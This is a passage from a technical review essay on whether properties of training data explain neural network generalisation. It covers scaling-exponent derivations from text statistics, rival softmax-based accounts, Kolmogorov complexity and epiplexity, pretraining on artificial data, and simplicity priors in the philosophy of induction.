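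This hypothesis is more specific than compositional sparsity because it depends on what the training text contains, not only on what a computer could calculate. Researchers could test it by removing worked steps from the text but keeping the questions and final answers. They could also count how often worked steps occur for different kinds of problem. But this count could not predict which problems a model would learn to solve until researchers know how much intermediate information a network needs, which Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question.

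## Predicting scaling laws from the statistics of text

Nobody can yet make a forecast from a count of worked steps, but other properties of text are easier to measure, and we can compare them with precise numbers from the loss curves of language models. The most useful of these numbers is the scaling exponent for data. Predicting its value is a harder test of a theory than predicting that the loss follows a power law. If the exponent were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, a theory would predict it to within 0.01 by luck only about 4% of the time. And if the theory uses only measurements of the text, nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the network. Success on several different texts would be strong evidence that the data determine the exponent, at least for networks like those tested.

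### Earlier theories

Sharma and Kaplan's relation 4/d was an early attempt to predict a scaling law from data, based on the data's dimension. Most other theories assume a power law in the data and derive one in the loss. Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully did this in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Their artificial data vary in many independent directions, and the variance along the kth strongest direction falls as a power of k. Their network has random features, meaning that only its last layer is trained and the earlier weights keep their random starting values.

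Suppose the variance along the kth direction is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and a model with N features captures roughly the N strongest directions. The variance it misses is the sum of the remaining terms, which is proportional to N^(−a). If a is 1, doubling the number of features halves the loss.

Eric Michaud and colleagues replaced directions with skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They conjectured that prediction involves many separate skills, that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that networks learn the most common skills first. The same sum then gives a power law. The model also gives an exponent for data, because a network cannot learn a skill that its training examples never use. If a is 1, the thousandth skill is needed about once in a million examples. A network trained on a million examples therefore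 learns about a thousand skills and is left with a loss proportional to 1/1,000, so the exponent for data is 1/2.

Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposed a model of data that covers both skills and low-dimensional surfaces. Each possible input is a point on a high-dimensional grid. Brill links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both, and assumes that the links are random. When links are rare, the points form many separate clusters, each of which acts as one skill. When links are common, one cluster is much larger than the rest, and the task becomes Sharma and Kaplan's problem of approximating one function on a surface. At the threshold between the two cases, cluster sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, the kth largest cluster has size proportional to 1/k², which again gives an exponent of 1/2 for data.

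That is well above the values of around 0.1 that Brill cites as common in real networks. The model also gives no way to tell how close English is to the threshold, and Brill tested it only on artificial datasets. It could explain why skills might have power-law frequencies, but it does not yet predict anything about text.

One interpretation of these theories is that scaling laws are properties of datasets, and that any sufficiently expressive network will show them. On this view, real data contain so much fine detail that there is always more to learn, and networks learn the strongest regularities first. Simon and colleagues describe work by Saxe and colleagues showing that networks without nonlinear units do learn in this order, given suitable starting weights. It is a hypothesis that language models do too. The view also allows a network's architecture to change the constant in front of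 the power law, but not the exponent.

### From correlations and entropy to an exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents the first theory that predicts the scaling exponent for language models from measurements of real text, with no adjustable parameters. Its central idea is that more training text lets a model use words further back when predicting the next one. Cagnetta and a co-author had earlier worked on the random hierarchy model.

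The prediction starts with how strongly tokens n places apart are correlated. For each pair of tokens, such as "king" and "queen", the correlation is the probability of finding the second exactly n places after the first, minus the probability expected if the two were unrelated. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, this gives a table of about 67 million numbers for each distance. The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern, and falls roughly as n^(−β). In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces this value by a factor of about 7.6.

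A limited sample hides weak correlations. If the training text has D tokens, chance shifts each entry in the table by something like 1/√D. The correlations at distance n stand out only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise, so the longest distance that the text can resolve, n*, grows as

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

For TinyStories, ten times as much text makes n* about 3.7 times as long.

The other measurement is how much a longer context helps. The conditional entropy Hₙ is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from only the previous n tokens. It never rises as n grows, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between Hₙ and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ). For TinyStories γ is 0.325, so making the context 3.7 times as long reduces the gap by about 35%.

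Now suppose that a model trained on D tokens makes full use of the context up to n* and no use of anything beyond it. Its loss above the floor is then proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which gives

loss − floor ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The scaling exponent is therefore γ/(2β), or 0.185 for TinyStories.

Whether the assumption of full use holds depends partly on the learner, because a model might detect that distant words matter long before it learns to use them well. If the loss from using them poorly falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so the data alone determine it only when δ is larger. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this condition for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, and the loss from poor use did fall faster than D^(−γ/(2β)). They expect the condition to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and tables of n-grams, which would suffer from the curse of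 dimensionality as the context grew.

To test the formula, they trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes from TinyStories and from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Most models had about 98 million parameters, and the largest had 600 million.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
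| Predicted scaling exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured scaling exponent, eight smallest samples | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured ranges are 95% intervals, and both overlap with the predictions.

The theory also makes a prediction for each context length n. When the loss is plotted against the amount of training text, each n gives a different curve. These curves should coincide if the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ, and in the experiments they nearly did. This is stronger evidence than the exponent alone, because a wrong theory would be less likely to predict the whole course of learning at many context lengths.

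### How far the match goes

β passes the test of independence easily, since anyone can calculate it by counting pairs of tokens. γ is more awkward. There are more than 10⁶² possible contexts of 16 tokens, so counting cannot give their entropies. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of trained language models as estimates, which means that γ and the learning curve come from the same kind of network.

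β links the two and does not depend on any network, so the reasoning is not circular. GPT-2-style models, LLaMA-style models, Mamba and a method that looks up matching strings in the training text all gave much the same entropy curve, which is good evidence that γ describes the text. An earlier estimate from file compression was lower, at 0.23, but it was for individual characters and mostly news articles.

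Other parts of the match are less secure. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and β comes from the first. The central value of γ for WikiText is based on three points. For LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories, the curves coincided best with β at about 0.65, which would make the predicted exponent 0.25, but the loss still fell with an exponent of 0.185. Including the 12 smallest samples in the TinyStories fit lowered the measured range to between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps with the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once n* approaches a model's maximum context length.

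Even the largest samples in these experiments can only be used to detect correlations across a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open whether the formula holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of over 100,000. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) offers some support for one of the formula's assumptions at greater distances. In books and scientific papers, the average number of bits that a model needed to encode the next piece of text kept falling as the context grew by a factor of about 4,000. The information shared by adjacent stretches of text also grew as a power of their length, with exponents between 0.60 and 0.66 for books. If entropy approaches its limit as n^(−γ), that exponent should be 1 − γ, which puts γ between 0.34 and 0.40. The power law for entropy therefore seems to extend well beyond a few sentences,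 but this doesn't show whether models learn to use distant text as soon as it becomes detectable.

Simon and colleagues call predicting exponents a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, but they conclude that no framework can yet do this reliably across realistic settings. They wrote this two months after Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation, which they cited as progress. Their conclusion seems fair, because the derivation was tested on only two small datasets and one family of architectures, which do not cover a range of realistic settings. The derivation could still be correct where it was tested.

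### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, used training data without power laws. They took 8,192 points and joined about 53,000 pairs at random, so each point had about 13 neighbours on average. A random walk on this graph starts at one point and repeatedly moves to a neighbour, chosen with equal probability. The sequence of visited points is the training text, and each point is a token. Unlike English, this text has no long tail of rare tokens, and correlations between steps fade exponentially with the distance between them.

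The loss of small two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. For data, the best power law had a mean squared error 24 times smaller than the best exponential curve.

Ordinary statistics explains part of this. Predicting the walk requires only a table of how often each point follows each other point. Estimating the table by counting D examples would get each probability wrong by roughly 1/√D. The excess loss grows with the square of that error, so it falls as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1 that comes from averaging over more examples. The transformers' loss fell more slowly than this.

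Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They generated text from a table of bigram frequencies, then from transformers with one and two layers that they had trained on web pages, and finally used the web pages themselves, from FineWeb-Edu. These are the average exponents for two-layer transformers trained on each kind of sequence:

| Training sequences | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
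|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from bigram frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random walks are a counterexample to the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data, so a smooth scaling curve is not evidence of Zipf's law, fractal detail or a hidden list of skills. Barkeshli and colleagues add that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold, so Sharma and Kaplan's explanation does not seem to apply either. They found similar results on graphs in which the number of neighbours does follow a power law.

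The experiment does not rule out the weaker claim that the data affect the exponent. The table gives some support for this claim, since the exponents changed from row to row even though every row but the last used artificial sequences. But the exponent for web page data also depended on the set-up. It was 0.41 in the runs shown in the table and 0.51 in others with a different parameterisation, context length and batch size. This is hard to reconcile with the view that exponents depend only on the dataset.

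The derivation from language statistics is also compatible with this experiment, because its mechanism plays no role in a random walk. The next point depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't improve prediction. All the improvement comes from better use of a single token of context, which is the part of learning that δ describes. However, the experiment shows that this part can produce a power law by itself, so researchers need to check which of the two mechanisms is responsible before they apply the formula to a new dataset or network.

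### The case for fixed exponents

In a rival theory, the exponents depend mainly on the network. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the loss of current language models falls as training time to the power −1/3 for almost any kind of text. The data would affect only the constant in front of the power law.

The argument concerns the softmax, a function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. A language model uses one to produce probabilities for the next token, and others in its attention layers to set the weight of each earlier token. A softmax can give one option a probability close to 1 only if the scores are very large. Once their typical size, s, is large, most of the remaining loss comes from inputs where the two best options are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s. The loss is then proportional to 1/s, and its slope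 with respect to s is proportional to 1/s². Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to that slope, so s³ grows in proportion to training time, and the loss falls as time^(−1/3). When a model sees each text only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the exponent for data is also 1/3.

Liu and Gore propose similar rules for network size, in which part of the loss is inversely proportional to width and another part to depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as the cube of either, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size.

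Real models fit the prediction for training time fairly well. Liu and Gore found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 in four Pythia models. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla models had reported an exponent of 0.28 for data, and a later refit of the same results gave 0.37.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, looked for the mechanism inside the networks. In Pythia's largest model, the scores in some attention layers grew at about the predicted rate late in training, but those in the output layer did not. They then bypassed the output softmax by training a small model to match another model's raw output scores. Attention scores still grew in the same way, and the loss late in training still fell with an exponent of about 1/3. These results are direct evidence for the theory's mechanism, but they come from a few families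 of models and mostly from observing them during training.

An exponent of 1/3 is about twice what Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Part of the gap may come from how researchers fit the curves. For example, if a loss can't fall below a floor of 1.6, and ten times as much data lowers it from 2.6 to 2.1, the part above the floor halves, so the exponent is 0.30. A straight-line fit that ignored the floor would give 0.09. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can lower an exponent by more than half. Liu and colleagues object that the data analysis behind the language derivation leaves it out.

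This objection is serious. Ignoring the floor lowers both γ and the measured scaling exponent, so the two sides of the formula could agree while both were too low. But the objection would not affect the underlying claim that a model trained on D tokens does about as well as an ideal predictor with n* tokens of context, because that claim does not depend on how the entropy falls.

Liu and Gore suggest another way to reconcile the two theories. Early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, exponents may depend on the data, as in the range of 0.14 to 0.19 from language statistics. Later, as the predictions become more certain, the softmax determines the exponents instead. The two theories also describe different experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues tuned a separate model for each sample size, so that the shortage of text was the main limit, while Liu and Gore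 describe a single pass through the data, in which more text also means more training steps.

Training one architecture on texts with very different values of γ/(2β) would help to decide between the derivation and Liu and Gore's account, because the derivation predicts a different exponent for each text and Liu and Gore predict the same exponent for all of them. The existing results slightly favour the derivation, since the measured ranges for TinyStories and WikiText do not overlap when both fits use the eight smallest samples. However, the ranges do overlap when the TinyStories fit uses 12, and the two texts' values of γ/(2β) are too similar for a strong test.

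### Loss and capabilities

Even a complete theory of scaling exponents might not explain what language models can do. One argument for this starts from Maloney, Roberts and Sully's result that a power law in the covariance of the data is enough to produce a scaling law, even in a network with random features. Someone could generate meaningless data with the same covariance as text. A network trained on this data would improve along a similar curve and learn to predict the data very well, but would never learn to write a program. The abilities of language models must therefore come from some property of text that its covariance does not capture.

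*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a simple model that represents each token by a fixed random vector and predicts the next token from the current one. It derives the model's excess loss from the width of the vectors, the size of the vocabulary and the exponent in Zipf's law. Experiments on two collections of real text closely matched the predicted curves. But a bigram model can use only pairs of tokens, so this match does not show that statistics of pairs are enough to predict scaling laws for a model that reads whole paragraphs.

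The derivation for language uses more than the correlations between pairs of tokens. β is a second-order statistic, computed from the covariance of two tokens at a time, but γ also depends on higher-order statistics, because it measures how well all of the previous n tokens together predict the next one. For example, if the third of three binary digits is the parity of two random ones, the covariance between any two digits is zero, yet the first two together determine the third, reducing its entropy from one bit to zero. Two texts could therefore have the same correlations between pairs, and so the same β, but different values of γ and different scaling exponents. For TinyStories, the estimate of γ uses contexts of up to 16 tokens, and so reflects the statistics of up to 17 tokens at a time.

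The argument's first step is correct for Gaussian data, where the covariance determines all the entropies, but text is not Gaussian. Random features are probably not enough either, because Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail for networks that cannot learn to use a long context efficiently.

The formula can work only if pairs of tokens give some sign of the more complicated relations around them. A text built entirely from triples like those in the parity example would have no correlations between pairs to detect, so n* would never grow, even though a longer context would be very informative. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz similarly require small parts of an input to correlate with the label. Real text seems to meet the formula's condition, at least over the distances that Cagnetta and colleagues tested.

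The argument's conclusion holds even without its first step. Cagnetta and colleagues note that artificial hierarchical languages can also have entropies that fall as a power law, and that researchers can vary β and γ independently in them. If such a language had the same β and γ as WikiText, the formula would predict the same scaling exponent of 0.14, provided that networks learned to use the context quickly enough. But a model trained on this language would learn nothing about history, chemistry or anything else in Wikipedia, because β and γ leave out most of what makes text useful to learn from.

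Average loss also hides improvements that matter a great deal to users, so the loss curve alone does not show which abilities a model has. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a certain kind of chemistry problem. If a model goes from giving these tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.00005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. A gradual change in loss can also produce a sudden change in a test score. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of the calculations, and at 95% per step it will complete about 60%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring of this kind accounts for much of the abruptness.

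Loss and ability are still related, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that the relation depends mainly on the training text. A general enough theory of data would have to explain how. Michaud and colleagues' account has the right form, because it breaks the smooth fall in loss into separate skills, each of which a network learns at a particular point. To forecast an ability from this account, researchers would need to know which skills are needed to predict a text, and how often. To pass the test of independence, they would have to find this out without looking at what trained networks had learned.

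## Compressibility of the data, and whether simplicity is a universal guide

Data with gradual shading, nested phrases or correlated words can be described more briefly than by listing every value. Some researchers therefore try to explain generalisation by compressibility itself, which could cover photographs, text and tables.

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints a given string and stops. If a string of a million binary digits repeats 01 to the end, a program of a few dozen characters can print it. If the string instead records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a million of those strings has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

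Switching to another programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can compute this complexity for every string. Researchers can only find upper limits, by compressing the data and adding the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file.

### Simple data and simple functions

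Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that networks succeed in so many domains because real data are highly compressible and networks favour compressible functions. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible labellings, nearly all of which are incompressible, so on this view it describes data very unlike those found in the real world.

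Goldblum and colleagues used trained classifiers as compressors to show that real labels are compressible. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability p, a standard code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. The classifier must be stored too, so its compressed size counts towards the total. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, a 40,000-bit classifier that needed half a bit per label would bring the total to 65,000 bits, compared with 166,000 for a plain list. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large reductions with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with perceptrons on most of the tabular datasets they tried. They also proved that, on a large enough set of random labels, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the training data.

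In one of several experiments on networks, the team turned rows of tables into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks to predict outcomes such as airline delays. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, so filters designed for photographs were badly suited to them. The networks still predicted well, and a bound on their test error, calculated from their training error and compressed size, came close to the actual value.

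Another experiment used number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions. For example, the expression (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest expression for it. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, but untrained GPT-2 networks also produced repetitive strings far more often than complicated ones.

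The experiment with tables shows that a bias designed for one domain can be useful in another, but not that this bias was the best available, since methods based on decision trees still performed better on such tables at the time.

Later work has found that trained networks are even more compressible than they seemed. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a method in which a student network generates samples, a stronger teacher network chooses among them, and the student trains on the chosen ones. A record of the teacher's choices is enough to reconstruct the student, and this record takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. For language models with billions of parameters, this method gives the tightest generalisation bounds so far, and the bounds become tighter as the models grow.

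Goldblum and colleagues also point out a limit to the match. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so many short algorithms that would generalise well take too long for it to run. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for this because it measures a program's length and ignores its running time.

### Why a short description is not enough

Suppose someone encrypts an encyclopaedia with a 256-bit key. The compressed encyclopaedia, the encryption program and the key together describe the encrypted file, so its shortest description is barely longer than the original's. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible learner without the key can distinguish the file from random bits, and a language model trained on it would learn nothing. Counting only fast programs would not exclude this case, because encryption is fast.

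High complexity is not a reliable sign of learnable structure either. A record of coin tosses has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length but contains nothing to learn. Kolmogorov complexity combines a string's patterns and its noise in one number. An older measure called sophistication is meant to separate them by identifying the simplest set of which the string is a typical member, but it still assumes unlimited computation.

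Because Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels with trained networks, their experiments show that networks can compress these labels, which is a narrower claim than the one about Kolmogorov complexity. Labels generated with a secret key, like those that defeat compositional sparsity, would also have a short description, but a network could neither compress nor learn them.

Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) had already considered computation time in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* They conjectured that the shortest descriptions of the world take a long time to run, even on many computers in parallel, and that this explains why deeper networks do better. The conjecture doesn't provide a way to measure how much a particular learner could get from a particular dataset.

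### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose such a measure. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within a time limit T. For a random dataset X, choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to store the dataset using the program. For the program with the lowest total, the first term is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data and the second is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

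For coin tosses, the best program gives every string the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero and entropy is at its maximum. For a string that repeats 01, both are close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, averaged over its possible keys, has almost the same epiplexity and entropy as coin tosses.

Their clearest contrast comes from cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of cells holds zeros and ones, and each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given its starting state:

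| Rule | Next value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the starting pattern just moves along the row, and the networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and the networks kept improving with more training. The three programs that generate the data are almost equally short and fast, so neither Kolmogorov complexity nor running time explains the difference.

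Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The easier of their two methods takes the area under a network's loss curve and above its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is 3 million bits. If the same fall takes a thousand tokens, the area is 3,000 bits, and if the loss never falls, the area is zero. This method is a heuristic, while the other uses requential coding and is more rigorous but slower. The heuristic usually gave estimates several times larger, though the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

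In experiments with networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail in the pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images.

They also presented the same chess games in two orders, with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is harder. Networks that saw the position first had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, these networks did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which player was ahead. Low training loss was therefore a poor guide to which network had learned more about chess.

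There is still little evidence that epiplexity predicts transfer. Finzi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which one method of selecting training text gave better results than ordinary sampling. They found that the method also gave higher epiplexity, but this is a single comparison. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports gains from artificial data chosen for high epiplexity, but they were small compared with the variation between random seeds.

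Epiplexity also cannot yet explain scaling laws. If the loss above its floor is (D/D₀)^(−β) after D tokens, the area method gives

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

With large datasets, a smaller scaling exponent β means higher epiplexity. But calculating epiplexity requires already knowing β, so epiplexity cannot be used to predict β.

### Whether epiplexity is a property of the data

Epiplexity is defined relative to an observer, but it arguably still passes the test of independence because its definition mentions no neural network. Once the time limit is fixed, epiplexity depends only on the distribution of the data, much as the solubility of salt in water is a property of salt. Rules 30 and 54 gave different results with the same kind of network, so the difference came from the data. The result for pseudorandom data applies to every efficient program, whatever its design.

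The case against simplicity as a universal guide starts with rule 54. When networks predicted the final state directly, estimated epiplexity rose with computation, probably because the networks learned more about the travelling patterns. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate states did better, and the estimate dropped abruptly. Applying the rule repeatedly needs only a short program but more computation. The structure found in the same data therefore changed with the budget, from a catalogue of patterns to an eight-bit rule.

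Parity is a harder case. Suppose each label is the parity of the same 100 bits of a 1,000-bit input. A fast program of little more than 1,000 bits can list the relevant bits and predict every label, so the labels have a little structure and no randomness by the definition. But Shoshani and Shamir's theorem implies that gradient descent on a standard network with one hidden layer would make no meaningful progress in a feasible time. An estimate from that network's loss curve would give no structure and one bit of randomness per label.

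Finzi and colleagues mention that one could count only the models that a given architecture and training procedure can reach. The definition would then agree with the loss curve, but it would depend on the learner. A definition that is independent of the learner can be wrong about what networks learn.

Small details of the learner can determine which properties of data matter. *Structure, Dimensionality, and Distribution Shape* (2026) found that, for models trained on recordings of brain activity, the distribution of values in the training data could affect transfer, depending on whether the model first rescaled each stretch of input. Changing only that setting made the effect appear.

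A measure of total structure also doesn't distinguish structure that is useful for a given task from structure that isn't. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) shows this with two artificial datasets. Dataset A had elaborate repeating templates, but only 10% of its sequences contained the clue needed for a later task. Dataset B had simpler templates and the clue in 95% of its sequences. A scored higher on total learned structure in all three runs. When Li changed the templates and tested the networks on the task, those trained on B did better by 25 and 47 percentage points in two runs and worse by less than one point in the third.

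This is a fair warning, but it does not directly test epiplexity. Li's score depended almost entirely on the lowest loss a network reached, whereas Finzi and colleagues distinguish epiplexity from low loss. They also say that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

Epiplexity seems best understood as a measure of how data relate to a class of learners. The wider the class, the closer this comes to a theory of data. If estimates from a small transformer predicted how much a very different network would gain from the same data, that would be good evidence that epiplexity reflects something in the data themselves.

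### Learning from data without meaning

If domains share useful structure, a network should be able to learn some of it from data unrelated to the task. Researchers have tested this by training language models on artificial sequences before training them on text.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) trained models on formal languages, such as well-formed sequences of brackets, before ordinary text. The languages that helped most had hierarchical structure, and transformers could learn them in a way that carried over to longer sequences. Starting with these languages worked better than starting with ordinary text. Hierarchy in the data was not enough, because the benefit also depended on what transformers could learn.

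Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used data further removed from language. Each cell in a 12 by 12 grid held one of ten symbols, and a small random network set its next symbol from the cells around it. Every sequence had its own random network, so a model could predict the sequence only by inferring the rule from the earlier part of it. Models trained on 164 million tokens of this data and then on text reached perplexity (the exponential of the loss) up to 6% lower in the main comparisons. This first stage also did better than one with 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

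The transfer was broad, but the best level of complexity depended on the domain. Simpler sequences, which the file compressor gzip could shrink more, were better preparation for computer code, while more complex ones were better for web text and mathematics.

Most of the gain from training first on artificial data may be due to a poor baseline. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement with the original set-up. They then reduced the spread of the initial token embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This improved both the models trained first on artificial data and those trained only on text, but the text-only models improved more, and the gap closed. With total computation fixed, training first on artificial data never gave a lower loss on text than training only on text, even when the text-only models had to repeat the same 100 million tokens.

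However, artificial data did help when models also trained on a small amount of text. With better starting values, models that saw 50 or 100 million tokens of text still benefited from a first stage of training on brackets or cellular automata. By a billion tokens the advantage was gone. Stern and colleagues also found that models forgot what they had learned in the first stage once training on text began. Artificial data and text therefore seem to share some useful structure, but text is a better source of it, even in small amounts.

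In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on no natural data. One network wrote short programs, and a second learned to predict the bytes that the programs printed. The first got a higher reward when a program's output pushed the second network's weights further in the direction they had recently been moving. This favoured programs that built on what the second network had already learned. The second network's loss on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA fell roughly as a power law with more computation, even though natural data had influenced only the choice of training settings.

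When the team in this experiment drew programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, the loss on natural data fell much more slowly. None of the 164 million programs drawn this way printed the Fibonacci sequence, which the trained program writer had found by round 512. When the training data came from random grammars with nested phrases, the networks did better on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

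Cowsik and colleagues conclude that natural data contain both universal structure, which many processes share, and contingent information, such as facts about our world. Self-play can supply only the universal structure. This reading is plausible, but their largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of a large language model's ability comes from each kind of information.

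### One simplicity ordering or many

These experiments bear on an older philosophical dispute. One side holds that a single ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex should guide inference in every domain. Ray Solomonoff gave this view its most exact form in 1964. His method gives every program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), discards the programs that the data contradict, and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Suppose the data so far are 010101. If "repeat 01 forever" takes 10 bits and "print 010101, then only zeros" takes 16, the first has 64 times the weight of the second.

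If a program of k bits describes the process behind the data, the method's total loss is at most k bits more than the loss from predicting with that program from the start, however long the data continue. This bound holds because the correct program has a weight of at least 2^(−k) in the vote. It applies to weather, grammar or any other computable process, and requires no knowledge of the domain. However, no computer can carry out the method exactly.

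The other side holds that simplicity is a good guide only where it reflects facts about the domain. In *Reconstructing the Past* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that preferring the evolutionary tree that requires the fewest changes depends on assumptions about how evolution works. If some lineages change very quickly, for example, unrelated species can acquire the same trait independently, and the tree with the fewest changes may be wrong.

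John Norton argues in his material theory of induction that whether an inductive inference is justified always depends on facts about its subject matter. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because chemical elements are uniform in such properties. An inference of the same form about wax would be bad, because waxes are mixtures and lack this uniformity.

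Batterman and Woodward apply this view to networks. They reject any fixed order for trying hypotheses that is supposed to suit all data, such as straight lines before curves, or Karl Popper's advice to try the most falsifiable first. They add that describing the functions that networks learn as "simple" does not explain why those functions suit the data.

A good argument against treating simplicity as a universal guide is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the data. For any string, even a particular set of 50,000 random labels, one can invent a programming language in which a single command prints it. Solomonoff's defenders can reply that switching between ordinary languages changes the length of a program by a limited amount, perhaps a few thousand bits, which matters less as data accumulate. That is a good reply for a training set of trillions of tokens, but for a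 table of 200 patients the choice of language could determine the prediction, and choosing it well requires some knowledge of patients.

Evidence from networks counts against the idea that every domain needs its own specially designed learner. Transformers now work well on text, images and tables, and even convolutional networks did fairly well on tables. A general procedure can also be used to find which assumptions suit a domain. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 held-out examples to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's error on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error with over 99% probability. Sober or Norton could accept this, since testing on held-out examples is a way of learning facts about the domain.

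The evidence also counts against the idea that networks closely approximate Solomonoff's method. That method would learn a parity of 100 bits from a modest number of examples, because the program is short, but standard networks fail to do so. In Cowsik and colleagues' experiment, drawing programs by length alone was a slow way to prepare a network for natural data. The preference that works in practice seems to be for functions that are both simple and easy for gradient descent to find.

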